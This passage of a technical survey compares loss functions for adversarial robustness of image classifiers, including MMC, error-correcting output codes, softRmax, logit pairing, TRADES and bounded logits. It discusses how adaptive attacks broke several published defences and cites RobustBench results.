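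Squared error can also replace cross-entropy in adversarial training. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports that this somewhat reduced overfitting to the training attacks but didn't significantly improve performance, including under AutoAttack. The paper computes squared error between the softmax probabilities and the one-hot vector. Softmax reaches exactly 0 and 1 only with infinite logits, so this loss has no finite optimum and the experiment doesn't test the effect of a finite target.

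### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, chose targets that are as far apart as possible. Their network turns an image into a feature vector f, and each class k has a fixed centre μₖ in the same space. The Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss for an image of class t is

L = ½‖f − μₜ‖²

and the classifier chooses the class with the nearest centre. All K centres have the same length r, and their directions make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible.

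That angle follows from the squared length of the sum of K unit vectors, which is K plus the inner products of all K(K − 1) ordered pairs. The squared length can't be negative, so the average inner product is at least −1/(K − 1), and so is the largest. The best arrangement gives every pair an inner product of −1/(K − 1). For two classes the centres are the ends of a line segment, for three the corners of an equilateral triangle, and for four the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The algorithm builds the centres one coordinate at a time. It starts with (1, 0, 0, …), chooses each new vector's coordinates to give the required inner product with every earlier vector, sets one last coordinate to make the length 1, and then multiplies all the vectors by r.

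The squared distance between two centres is 2r²K/(K − 1). Pang and colleagues used r = 10, so with ten classes the centres are √222, or about 14.9, apart. One-hot vectors form the same shape at a smaller size, with a distance of √2 between them. MMC is therefore close to squared error with targets about ten times farther apart. (The feature vector may have extra coordinates, whose targets are zero.)

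The argument for MMC is based on sample density, the number of training images per unit of volume in feature space. Earlier work had suggested that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones. Pang and colleagues reasoned that packing each class's features tightly would provide enough samples locally. Under cross-entropy, features tend to spread out because the loss depends only on differences between logits. Under MMC, all features with loss L lie on a sphere of radius √(2L) around their centre, so the sphere shrinks and the density rises steeply as the loss falls.

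But the attacker changes pixels, and the density of the features doesn't determine how far a small pixel change moves them. Density also depends on scale. Dividing all features and centres by 10 makes the density 10ᵈ times higher in d dimensions, but doesn't change any image's class or its distance from the decision boundary in pixel space.

### MMC with and without adversarial training

The CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-32 under 50 steps of PGD were:

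| Training | Loss | Clean | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 1% or less | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Standard | MMC, random centres | 92.3% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 11.6% |
| Standard | MMC | 92.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Adversarial, targeted | Cross-entropy | 83.7% | 69.8% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Adversarial, targeted | MMC | 83.0% | 67.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% |
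| Adversarial, untargeted | Cross-entropy | 80.9% | 69.4% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Adversarial, untargeted | MMC | 81.8% | 70.1% | 55.0% | 27.7% |

Without adversarial training, MMC seemed to match an adversarially trained network at 16/255 (17.5% against 16.0%). Pang and colleagues also ran PGD for 100 and 200 steps, which made no further difference. They also ran SPSA, which left accuracy at 37% even with the most samples per step.

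Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, including MMC, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. MMC's largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, about what the squared distance of 222 between centres would produce. Gaps this large hinder attacks on cross-entropy, as they do after defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant, the remedy used against defensive distillation, lowered MMC's accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped softmax and minimised the squared distance between the image's features and the centre of each wrong class in turn. This lowered accuracy to below 0.5% with a perturbation limit of 0.031, just under 8/255.

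The published paper by Pang and colleagues lists attacks designed for MMC, and the targeted one minimises the same squared distance. This doesn't match the account of Tramèr and colleagues, who say that Pang and colleagues relied on cross-entropy in the original evaluation and did not try to adapt the attacks.

Their untargeted attack is weak because it maximises the distance from the true class's centre, which needn't bring the features any closer to another centre. With r = 10, if the attack moves a cat image's features from the cat centre to twice that vector, they travel 10 units, farther than the 7.5 units to the midpoint between two centres. The image is still classified as a cat, and its features are now about 23 units from every other centre instead of 15.

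Their targeted attack doesn't have this problem, but the paper describes one target label per attack, while Tramèr and colleagues tried all nine. This could account for much of the difference. If the attack failed on 26.6% of images for each target, and these failures were independent, four of the nine targets would be enough to reduce accuracy to 0.5%. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, but the other five targets gave the attack more chances to succeed.

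Tramèr and colleagues report no attack on the adversarially trained versions. The 45.1% at 16/255 is suspect because doubling the limit lowered that network's accuracy by only 8 points, compared with 32 for cross-entropy. When both losses used untargeted adversarial training, MMC led by 1.1 points at 8/255.

### Error-correcting output codes

An output code gives each class a string of bits, called a codeword, which the network learns to produce for inputs of that class. Engineers use such codes to send messages over noisy channels, because a receiver can still recognise a codeword after a few bits have flipped. Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, treated an attacker's perturbation as the noise.

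With bits of −1 and 1, the network has one raw output zᵢ for each bit i, and tanh confines it to that range. The decoder computes a correlation between the outputs and each class's codeword cₖ, then turns the correlations into probabilities without using exponentials:

ρₖ = Σᵢ cₖᵢ tanh(zᵢ), and pₖ = max(ρₖ, 0) / Σₘ max(ρₘ, 0)

For codewords of 0s and 1s, a sigmoid replaces tanh. A four-class code with four bits could be:

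| Class | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ship | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Truck | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

This is a Hadamard code, in which any two codewords differ in half of their bits and have a correlation of zero. Suppose a photograph of a cat produces tanh outputs of 0.9 for every bit, and an attacker then changes some of them:

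| tanh outputs | ρ for cat | ρ for dog | ρ for ship | ρ for truck | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cat, probability 1 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 | Cat, probability 0.67 |
| 0.9, −0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 1.8 | Three-way tie |
| 0.9, −0.9, 0.9, −0.9 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | Dog, probability 1 |

The four-bit code can detect one flipped bit but can't correct it. One-hot codewords also differ in two places, so the four-bit code has no advantage over them on this measure. Longer codes do better. In the 16-bit Hadamard code that Verma and Swami used for ten classes, any two codewords differ in eight bits, the most possible for a code of that size, so the decoder can correct three complete flips.

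More bits help only if the same perturbation doesn't flip them all. In the first-order estimate, the distance to the boundary is the gap between two classes' scores divided by the norm of that gap's gradient. If two codewords differ in eight bits, the gap and its gradient are each sums of eight terms. If the eight bits have identical gradients, and we ignore the curvature of tanh, both sums are eight times larger than for one bit and the distance stays the same. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and their sum is only about √8 times larger, so the distance grows by a factor of about 2.8.

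To make the bits less alike, Verma and Swami split them among four separate networks. Each network learns different groupings of the classes, such as cat and dog against ship and truck. Their results for CIFAR-10 under PGD, with a limit of 0.031, show how much this mattered:

| Outputs | Networks | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | One | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| 16-bit code, tanh | One | 86.6% | 9.9% |
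| 16-bit code, tanh | Four | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| 32-bit code, tanh | Four | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| 64-bit code, tanh | Four | 89.6% | 60.1% |
| Adversarial training | One | 87.1% | 47.0% |

### How attackers broke the codes

Verma and Swami also raised the perturbation limit and saw accuracy fall steeply, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same results, because accuracy was still nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that limit lets an attacker turn every image the same grey, so no ten-class classifier could do much better than guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time.

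They traced the problem to the code that computed the loss. It applied a sigmoid-type function to each output, then a logarithm, softmax and another logarithm for cross-entropy. This sequence is numerically very unstable. The decoding formula can also hide gradients by itself. If the cat photograph's outputs were 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the other three classes would each have a correlation of −0.4. The max function would replace these with zero, cat's probability would be exactly 1, and no small change to the image would alter the loss.

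Tramèr and colleagues removed the final sigmoid and the logarithm, and attacked with the margin loss. These changes reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 57% to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and counted an attack as successful if it succeeded at any step of the search, not only the last, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, reached a similar result with a different attack, which picks a target codeword and works on the raw outputs before tanh, always pushing the bit furthest from its target value. They gave each bit its own network, which should have made the bits even less alike. The code made the attack only slightly harder. At its strongest setting, the attack still reached the target class for 98.6%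 of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 100% for the Carlini–Wagner attack on an ordinary network. The perturbations were about 20% larger, with a typical change of 3 instead of 2.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The attack could also give the wrong class a high probability, which undermines Verma and Swami's suggestion that low confidence would expose adversarial examples.

Later codes need to be judged against these attacks. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports accuracy up to 17.4 points higher than Verma and Swami's method on CIFAR-10 under several well-known attacks. This isn't good evidence of robustness, because the accuracy of Verma and Swami's method under attack was later found to be below 5%.

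Chou and Chen (2025), in *Contrastive ECOC*, trained a network to learn its codewords from the data and tested it only with FGSM and PGD. On CIFAR-10, their three versions kept 21.9% to 40.8% accuracy under FGSM but only 2.4% to 14.5% under PGD. The version that kept 14.5% was also 2 points less accurate on clean images than a network with standard training. A stronger attack such as AutoAttack could lower even that 14.5%. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduced nearly all the tested image classifiers that lacked adversarial training to below 10% accuracy.

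### softRmax, a polynomial replacement for softmax

Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, kept cross-entropy but replaced softmax. Their function, softRmax, computes each probability from the distance between the score vector z and the one-hot vector eₖ of class k:

pₖ = ‖z − eₖ‖⁻² / Σₘ ‖z − eₘ‖⁻²

When z equals the true class's one-hot vector, that class has a probability of 1 and the loss is zero, so the optimum is finite. Far from all the one-hot vectors, the distances become nearly equal and every probability approaches 1/K. The cat photograph's scores of 2, 1 and −1 give probabilities of 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17. Multiplying the scores by 10 brings the probabilities closer together, to 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, whereas softmax would give the first class a probability of almost 1.

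Expanding the squared distance gives ‖z‖² − 2zₖ + 1. Only the middle term differs between classes, so the class with the highest score always has the highest probability. Like tanh, softRmax does not move a fixed network's decision boundary, and an attacker can ignore softRmax and attack the scores directly.

An attack on cross-entropy, however, can go in the wrong direction. If the scores are 1, 0 and 0, the loss is zero. Raising the cat score to 20 increases the loss to 1.03, although cat's lead is 20 times larger. At scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, where cat and dog tie, the loss is only 0.85. Wang and Loog describe this effect and count it as a source of robustness. They argue that it isn't gradient obfuscation, because the loss surface isn't rough. But the adversarial examples still exist and the loss leads the attack away from them, which is gradient masking in the sense used for the other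 defences.

The tests of softRmax used FGSM and 10 steps of BIM. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.1, accuracy under BIM was 44.3% with softRmax and 10.4% with softmax, and clean accuracy was 80.3% with both. On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, accuracy under BIM was 33.9% with softRmax and 0.02% with softmax.

Wang and Loog also tried a crude attack that uses no information about the network. They subtracted the average image of one digit from that of another and moved each pixel by the full limit in the direction of the difference. Against softRmax, this attack was stronger than the white-box targeted attack for eight of the ten digits. Against softmax, the white-box attack was stronger for every digit. Wang and Loog take this as confirmation that the flat tails protect the network, but it also shows that the gradients were unreliable and that their gradient attack made the network look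 more robust than it was.

Some of the improvement may be real. The size of the scores' input gradients, divided by the gap between the top two scores, was lower for softRmax on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This ratio uses the scores before softRmax is applied, so the function's flat tails can't have distorted it. Running AutoPGD with the margin loss on the scores would show how much robustness the lower ratio provides.

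### Self-adaptive logit balancing

A single target for every image does not account for some images being harder to classify than others. In *Self-adaptive logit balancing for deep neural network robustness*, Wei, Yao and Meng (2023) use one loss to penalise overconfidence and seek a suitable confidence for each image. A second loss regulates how the logits of the wrong classes are distributed, with the stated aim of resisting untargeted attacks. They report robustness competitive with advanced adversarial training, without training on adversarial examples. They also trained a separate detector, which identified four white-box gradient attacks with at least 95.5% accuracy.

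If the second loss makes the wrong classes' logits nearly equal, it may hinder an untargeted attack on cross-entropy by spreading the attack across all the wrong classes, as BLF does. It wouldn't hinder an attacker who targets each wrong class separately, so resistance to such untargeted attacks would be weak evidence that this defence is robust.

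## Bounded logits in adversarial training, compared with logit pairing and TRADES

Limits on the logits alone left CIFAR-10 networks with little or no accuracy under strong attacks, but they might still improve adversarial training, which already provides some robustness. Kanai and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples with BLF, logit squeezing or label smoothing, and compared them with the TRADES variant of adversarial training. When the attack maximised cross-entropy, BLF gained almost three points of accuracy over plain adversarial training. Against a targeted attack, BLF gained almost nothing, and TRADES did best.

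### Adversarial logit pairing

Ordinary adversarial training gives an image and its perturbed version the same label. Kannan and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't tell the network that the two are more alike than two different images of that class. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty that does. If a is the logit vector of the clean image and b that of its adversarial version, the loss is

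L = J + λ‖a − b‖²

where J is the loss from adversarial training and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For J, they computed cross-entropy on a mixture of clean and adversarial images.

Suppose a perturbation moves the cat photograph's logits from 2, 1 and −1 to 1.5, 1.5 and −1, so that cat ties with dog. The penalty is the squared distance between the two logit vectors, 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. No shorter move could produce a tie, because a logit gap changes by at most √2 times the distance between the vectors. Keeping that distance small relative to the gap therefore keeps the prediction from changing. But halving every logit would cut the penalty to 0.125 without moving the decision boundary, so a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking its logits.

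Logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN. Its ImageNet result attracted attention. Pairing achieved 27.9% accuracy against targeted attacks of up to ten steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255, while the best earlier defence had achieved 1.5%. Kannan and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 3.9% accuracy without pairing, so the pairing penalty seemed to be responsible for most of the improvement.

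### Longer attacks on logit pairing

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 reduced its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network predict the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Attacking this network took more steps than attacking an undefended one, and its loss surface was bumpier around some images, but both networks had roughly 0% accuracy at a perturbation size of 16/255.

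They also identified two departures from the min-max problem behind adversarial training. The network learned to predict labels from clean images, and the adversarial examples used in training were aimed at a particular wrong class. A targeted attack doesn't search for the perturbation that raises the loss most, so the network trains against a weaker attack.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from different, unreleased networks. Mosbach and colleagues add that the network Engstrom tested was trained with cross-entropy on clean images only, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training. The 0.6% is therefore strong evidence against the released network but weaker evidence against the combination.

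Mosbach and colleagues tested the combination. The table gives accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, with 10,000 starts on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, were targeted.

| Images used for cross-entropy | MNIST, 0.3 | With pairing | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | With pairing | Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | With pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
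| Clean only | 0.0% | 88.9% | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Half adversarial | 88.2% | 89.9% | 7.3% | 10.5% | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| All adversarial | 88.0% | 85.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

When half the images were adversarial, pairing raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points. When all the images were adversarial, it made almost no difference on two datasets and lowered accuracy on MNIST. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so chance could explain the 1.7-point gain on MNIST, though probably not the gains on the other two datasets. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that pairing may add some robustness, but much less than Kannan and colleagues claimed. They leave open whether the gain is real or comes from a distorted loss surface.

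The first row shows that pairing can replace adversarial labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy uses only clean images there, but the penalty requires an adversarial version of each image, so the network still learns from attacks. Pairing is therefore very different from logit squeezing, which generates no adversarial images. The same approach failed on Tiny ImageNet, where the accuracy of a network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% under a 10-step attack to 3.6% under the strongest attack.

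### How TRADES works

TRADES also combines a loss on clean images with a penalty on the difference between clean and perturbed outputs, but it measures the difference between probabilities. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting a classifier's errors under attack into two groups. Natural errors are images that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. Boundary errors are images that it gets right but that lie within the perturbation limit of the decision boundary. The two rates add up to the total error under attack, and TRADES has one term for each:

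L = −log pₜ + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p ‖ q)

Here p contains the probabilities for the clean image and q those for the perturbed image x + δ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for the weight that later work, such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), calls β. They also allow swapping p and q.

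TRADES training alternates between an attack and an update. The attack can't start at the clean image, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. It therefore starts by adding a little random noise, then takes PGD steps that increase the divergence. Unlike the attack in adversarial logit pairing, the TRADES attack doesn't use the label.

For the cat photograph, the clean probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. After the perturbation that ties the top two classes, they are 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. The clean loss is 0.349 and the divergence is 0.107, so with β = 6 the total is 0.99. Adding 1 to every logit of the perturbed image would change the pairing penalty but not the divergence.

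### How β trades clean accuracy for robustness

A classifier that always returns the same probabilities has a divergence of zero. If it gives three classes equal probability, its clean loss is ln 3, or about 1.10. The total TRADES loss for the cat photograph is higher than this once β exceeds about 7, so training with a very large β favours a network that ignores its input.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an input between 0 and 1 whose correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes is always right on clean inputs, but an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring stripe and so change the prediction. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is right half the time, and no attack can change its prediction. A small β favours the first classifier and a large β favours the second.

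On CIFAR-10 the trade-off is less extreme. For a ResNet-18 under 20 steps of PGD at 0.031, just under 8/255, they measured:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β grows, each point of accuracy gained under attack comes with a larger loss of accuracy on clean images. Raising β from 1 to 2 increased accuracy under attack by 3.5 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8, while raising it from 3 to 5 increased accuracy under attack by 1.0 and reduced clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, where the task is easier, clean accuracy fell by only 0.25 points over the whole range of β.

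With a wide residual network and β = 6, TRADES kept 56.61% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000. The small difference suggests that the loss surface doesn't obstruct longer attacks, whereas with logit squeezing it does. However, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines cases where TRADES appears more robust than it is.

### What BLF changes in adversarial training

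BLF adds no term to the loss. Training still minimises cross-entropy on the worst perturbation the attack can find, and only the step from pre-logits to probabilities is different:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log softmax(γ g(z(x + δ)))ₜ ]

This formula does not compare the perturbed image with the clean one, so the network could still give the true class the highest possible logit for one and the lowest for the other. TRADES penalises that difference directly, and raising β increases the penalty. Changing the scale γ does not shift the balance between clean accuracy and robustness as predictably as changing β does.

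Kanai and colleagues suggest that BLF may suit adversarial training better than logit squeezing or label smoothing because it leaves the objective unchanged, while the extra terms in those methods may disturb the min-max problem.

### Results on CIFAR-10

They trained a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-34-10 on adversarial examples and attacked both at 8/255. "Plain" in the table means adversarial training without any limit on the logits:

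| Network | Attack | Plain | Squeezing | Smoothing | BLF | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SPSA | 56.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 58.7% | 57.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Square Attack | 54.5% | 55.4% | 55.6% | 53.8% | 55.3% |
| ResNet-18 | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | 48.6% | 50.8% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| ResNet-18 | AutoPGD, targeted | 46.1% | 47.4% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 49.9% |
| WideResNet | SPSA | 60.6% | 61.5% | 60.0% | 62.3% | 61.3% |
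| WideResNet | Square Attack | 59.7% | 59.7% | 60.0% | 60.9% | 59.4% |
| WideResNet | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | 53.1% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| WideResNet | AutoPGD, targeted | 51.6% | 51.4% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 53.8% |

BLF's largest gains over plain adversarial training are under AutoPGD with cross-entropy, where it gains 2.9 points on ResNet-18 and 2.8 on the WideResNet. Under targeted AutoPGD, the strongest attack on every network in the table, BLF gains 0.1 points on ResNet-18 and loses 0.6 on the WideResNet, while TRADES gains 3.8 and 2.2.

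When the attack switches from cross-entropy to the targeted loss, BLF loses about five points on each network, compared with between 1.5 and 3.4 for every other method. As in standard training, BLF may be spreading the cross-entropy attack across all the wrong classes.

Kanai and colleagues repeated their tanh replacement test on the adversarially trained network, and PGD still did not do well. BLF's reversed slopes therefore probably explain little of the gain. But tanh also limits confidence, so a scattered cross-entropy attack could still explain it.

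The idea that extra loss terms interfere with adversarial training also fits these results poorly. TRADES has an extra term and did best under the targeted attack, and squeezing and smoothing both beat BLF on each network. Compared with plain adversarial training, squeezing gained 1.3 points and smoothing 1.5 on ResNet-18, but on the WideResNet squeezing lost 0.2 points and smoothing gained only 0.4.

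The abstract describes BLF with adversarial training as "superior or comparable" to logit regularisation and TRADES. This fits the results in the main text, which come from tests with PGD, SPSA and Square Attack. For example, BLF was the most robust method under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10. The description does not fit the results for targeted attacks, reported in an appendix, where TRADES leads BLF by 3.7 points on ResNet-18 and 2.8 on the WideResNet.

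The MNIST results are inconclusive. With perturbations limited to 0.15, half the training limit, the larger of two networks had 98.1% to 98.3% accuracy against targeted AutoPGD with every method, so the test was too easy to separate them. On the smaller network, accuracy was 92.4% with BLF, 91.9% with plain adversarial training and only 85.2% with TRADES. Kanai and colleagues suspect that TRADES did badly because they trained this small network with a limit of 0.3, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used 0.1 for theirs.

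### Tuning and computation

Each method except plain adversarial training has a constant to choose, and Kanai and colleagues tried five values of each constant. For the results in the table, they trained one network per value and tuned the constant separately for each attack. The BLF figures for two attacks may therefore come from different networks, although a defender can deploy only one.

Picking the best of five also favours the tuned methods slightly. In Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs, accuracy under attack varied by up to about 0.3 points for β between 1 and 5. If five equally good networks varied that much, the best would on average be 0.35 points above their mean. BLF's advantage of 0.1 points on ResNet-18 is smaller than that, while the 3.8 points for TRADES are much larger.

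The comparison should also consider clean accuracy, because adjusting β can raise robustness while lowering clean accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 with BLF classified 82.42% of clean images correctly. Kanai and colleagues show the other methods' clean accuracies only in a plot, which makes small differences hard to judge. They also kept the network from the epoch with the highest clean accuracy, which may not be the most robust one.

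BLF takes almost no computation, because it applies one simple function to ten numbers. Most of the time goes to adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues say typically takes more than ten times as long as standard training. Kannan and colleagues needed 53 graphics processors for about six days to train on ImageNet.

In experiments by Kanai and colleagues, TRADES took roughly 50% more computation than plain adversarial training or BLF, mostly because it used more attack steps. They used seven attack steps for plain adversarial training and BLF, which makes eight forward and backward passes per batch including the weight update. For TRADES they used ten steps and an update on both clean and perturbed images, which makes about twelve passes. With seven steps for every method, TRADES would take about nine passes to the others' eight. The longer attack might also account for part of TRADES's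 lead.

### RobustBench since 2020

RobustBench allows a comparison under a common test. These CIFAR-10 entries, from a copy of April 2026, show how far accuracy has moved since TRADES. The last column gives the lowest accuracy that any known attack has left:

| Training | Network | Synthetic images | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
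| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| TRADES loss, 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| TRADES loss, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| TRADES loss, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The TRADES network's 53.08% is close to the 53.8% that Kanai and colleagues measured for the same architecture, which suggests that their baseline was sound. Their plain adversarial training reached 51.6%, far better than the original network of Mądry and colleagues, so the rest of the training recipe can matter more than BLF.

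The top entry is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which used the TRADES loss with β = 5, ten attack steps, averaged weights and training images from generative models. Most of the progress since 2019 therefore came without a new loss. The rise from 53.08% to 67.31% came with a shallower network and 20 million extra images, although other parts of the training recipe changed too. Larger networks and more images added another 6.4 points.

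The recipe also includes label smoothing of 0.1, so a mild limit on the logits is compatible with the best known result. The result doesn't show how much the smoothing contributed, if anything.

Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that scale alone can improve robustness much further. Their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and they estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰. They predict that robust accuracy will plateau near 90%, partly because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their original labels, even to people.

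The leading model, for which Bunzel gives 75.28%, is MeanSparse, which takes the network of Bartoldson and colleagues and suppresses small variations in its internal features. An attack adapted to that operation, using AutoPGD with BPDA, reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. Like BLF, MeanSparse changes how a network computes its output and lost its apparent advantage under an attack designed around that change. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, encourages such adapted attacks so that defences don't become too specialised in resisting AutoAttack.

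Robustness still reduces clean accuracy. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel examined, published between 2018 and 2024, were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than models of the same or a similar architecture with standard training.

Small networks have improved too. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over four runs, for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training. Kanai and colleagues measured about the same for TRADES (49.9%) and four points less for their BLF network, but they used fewer attacks than AutoAttack includes. A similar 18-layer network on RobustBench, trained with 100 million synthetic images, reaches 58.50%.

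### Newer losses that act on the logits

Plain adversarial training and TRADES are still the usual starting points. For example, the 2026 paper *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* tests its add-on with both. Some newer methods change the loss itself.

The Decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss (2024) splits the divergence in TRADES into a weighted squared error between differences of logits and a cross-entropy with soft targets, so that each can be adjusted separately. On a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images, its robust accuracy on RobustBench is 67.73%, compared with 67.31% for the TRADES loss on the same network and amount of data, though its clean accuracy is 0.3 points lower. Without extra images, it reaches 57.09% robust accuracy on a WideResNet-34-10, four points above the original TRADES. But a 2020 method that also perturbs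 the weights during training had already reached 56.17% on that network, so the new loss may account for only part of the difference.

Low Temperature Distillation (2021) replaces one-hot labels with softer targets from a second network and reaches 56.94% on the same architecture, also without extra images. Soft targets give the logits a finite optimum, as label smoothing does. They also contain information about which wrong classes resemble the image, so it isn't possible to tell from the score how much each effect contributes.

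RobustBench also provides missing evidence on MMC, the loss that trains an image's features towards fixed centres. Pang and colleagues reported 55.0% accuracy under PGD for their network with untargeted adversarial training. The leaderboard lists their paper's ResNet-32 at 43.48%. Adversarial training thus gave the network real robustness, which MMC alone had not, but the PGD result overstated that robustness by more than eleven points.
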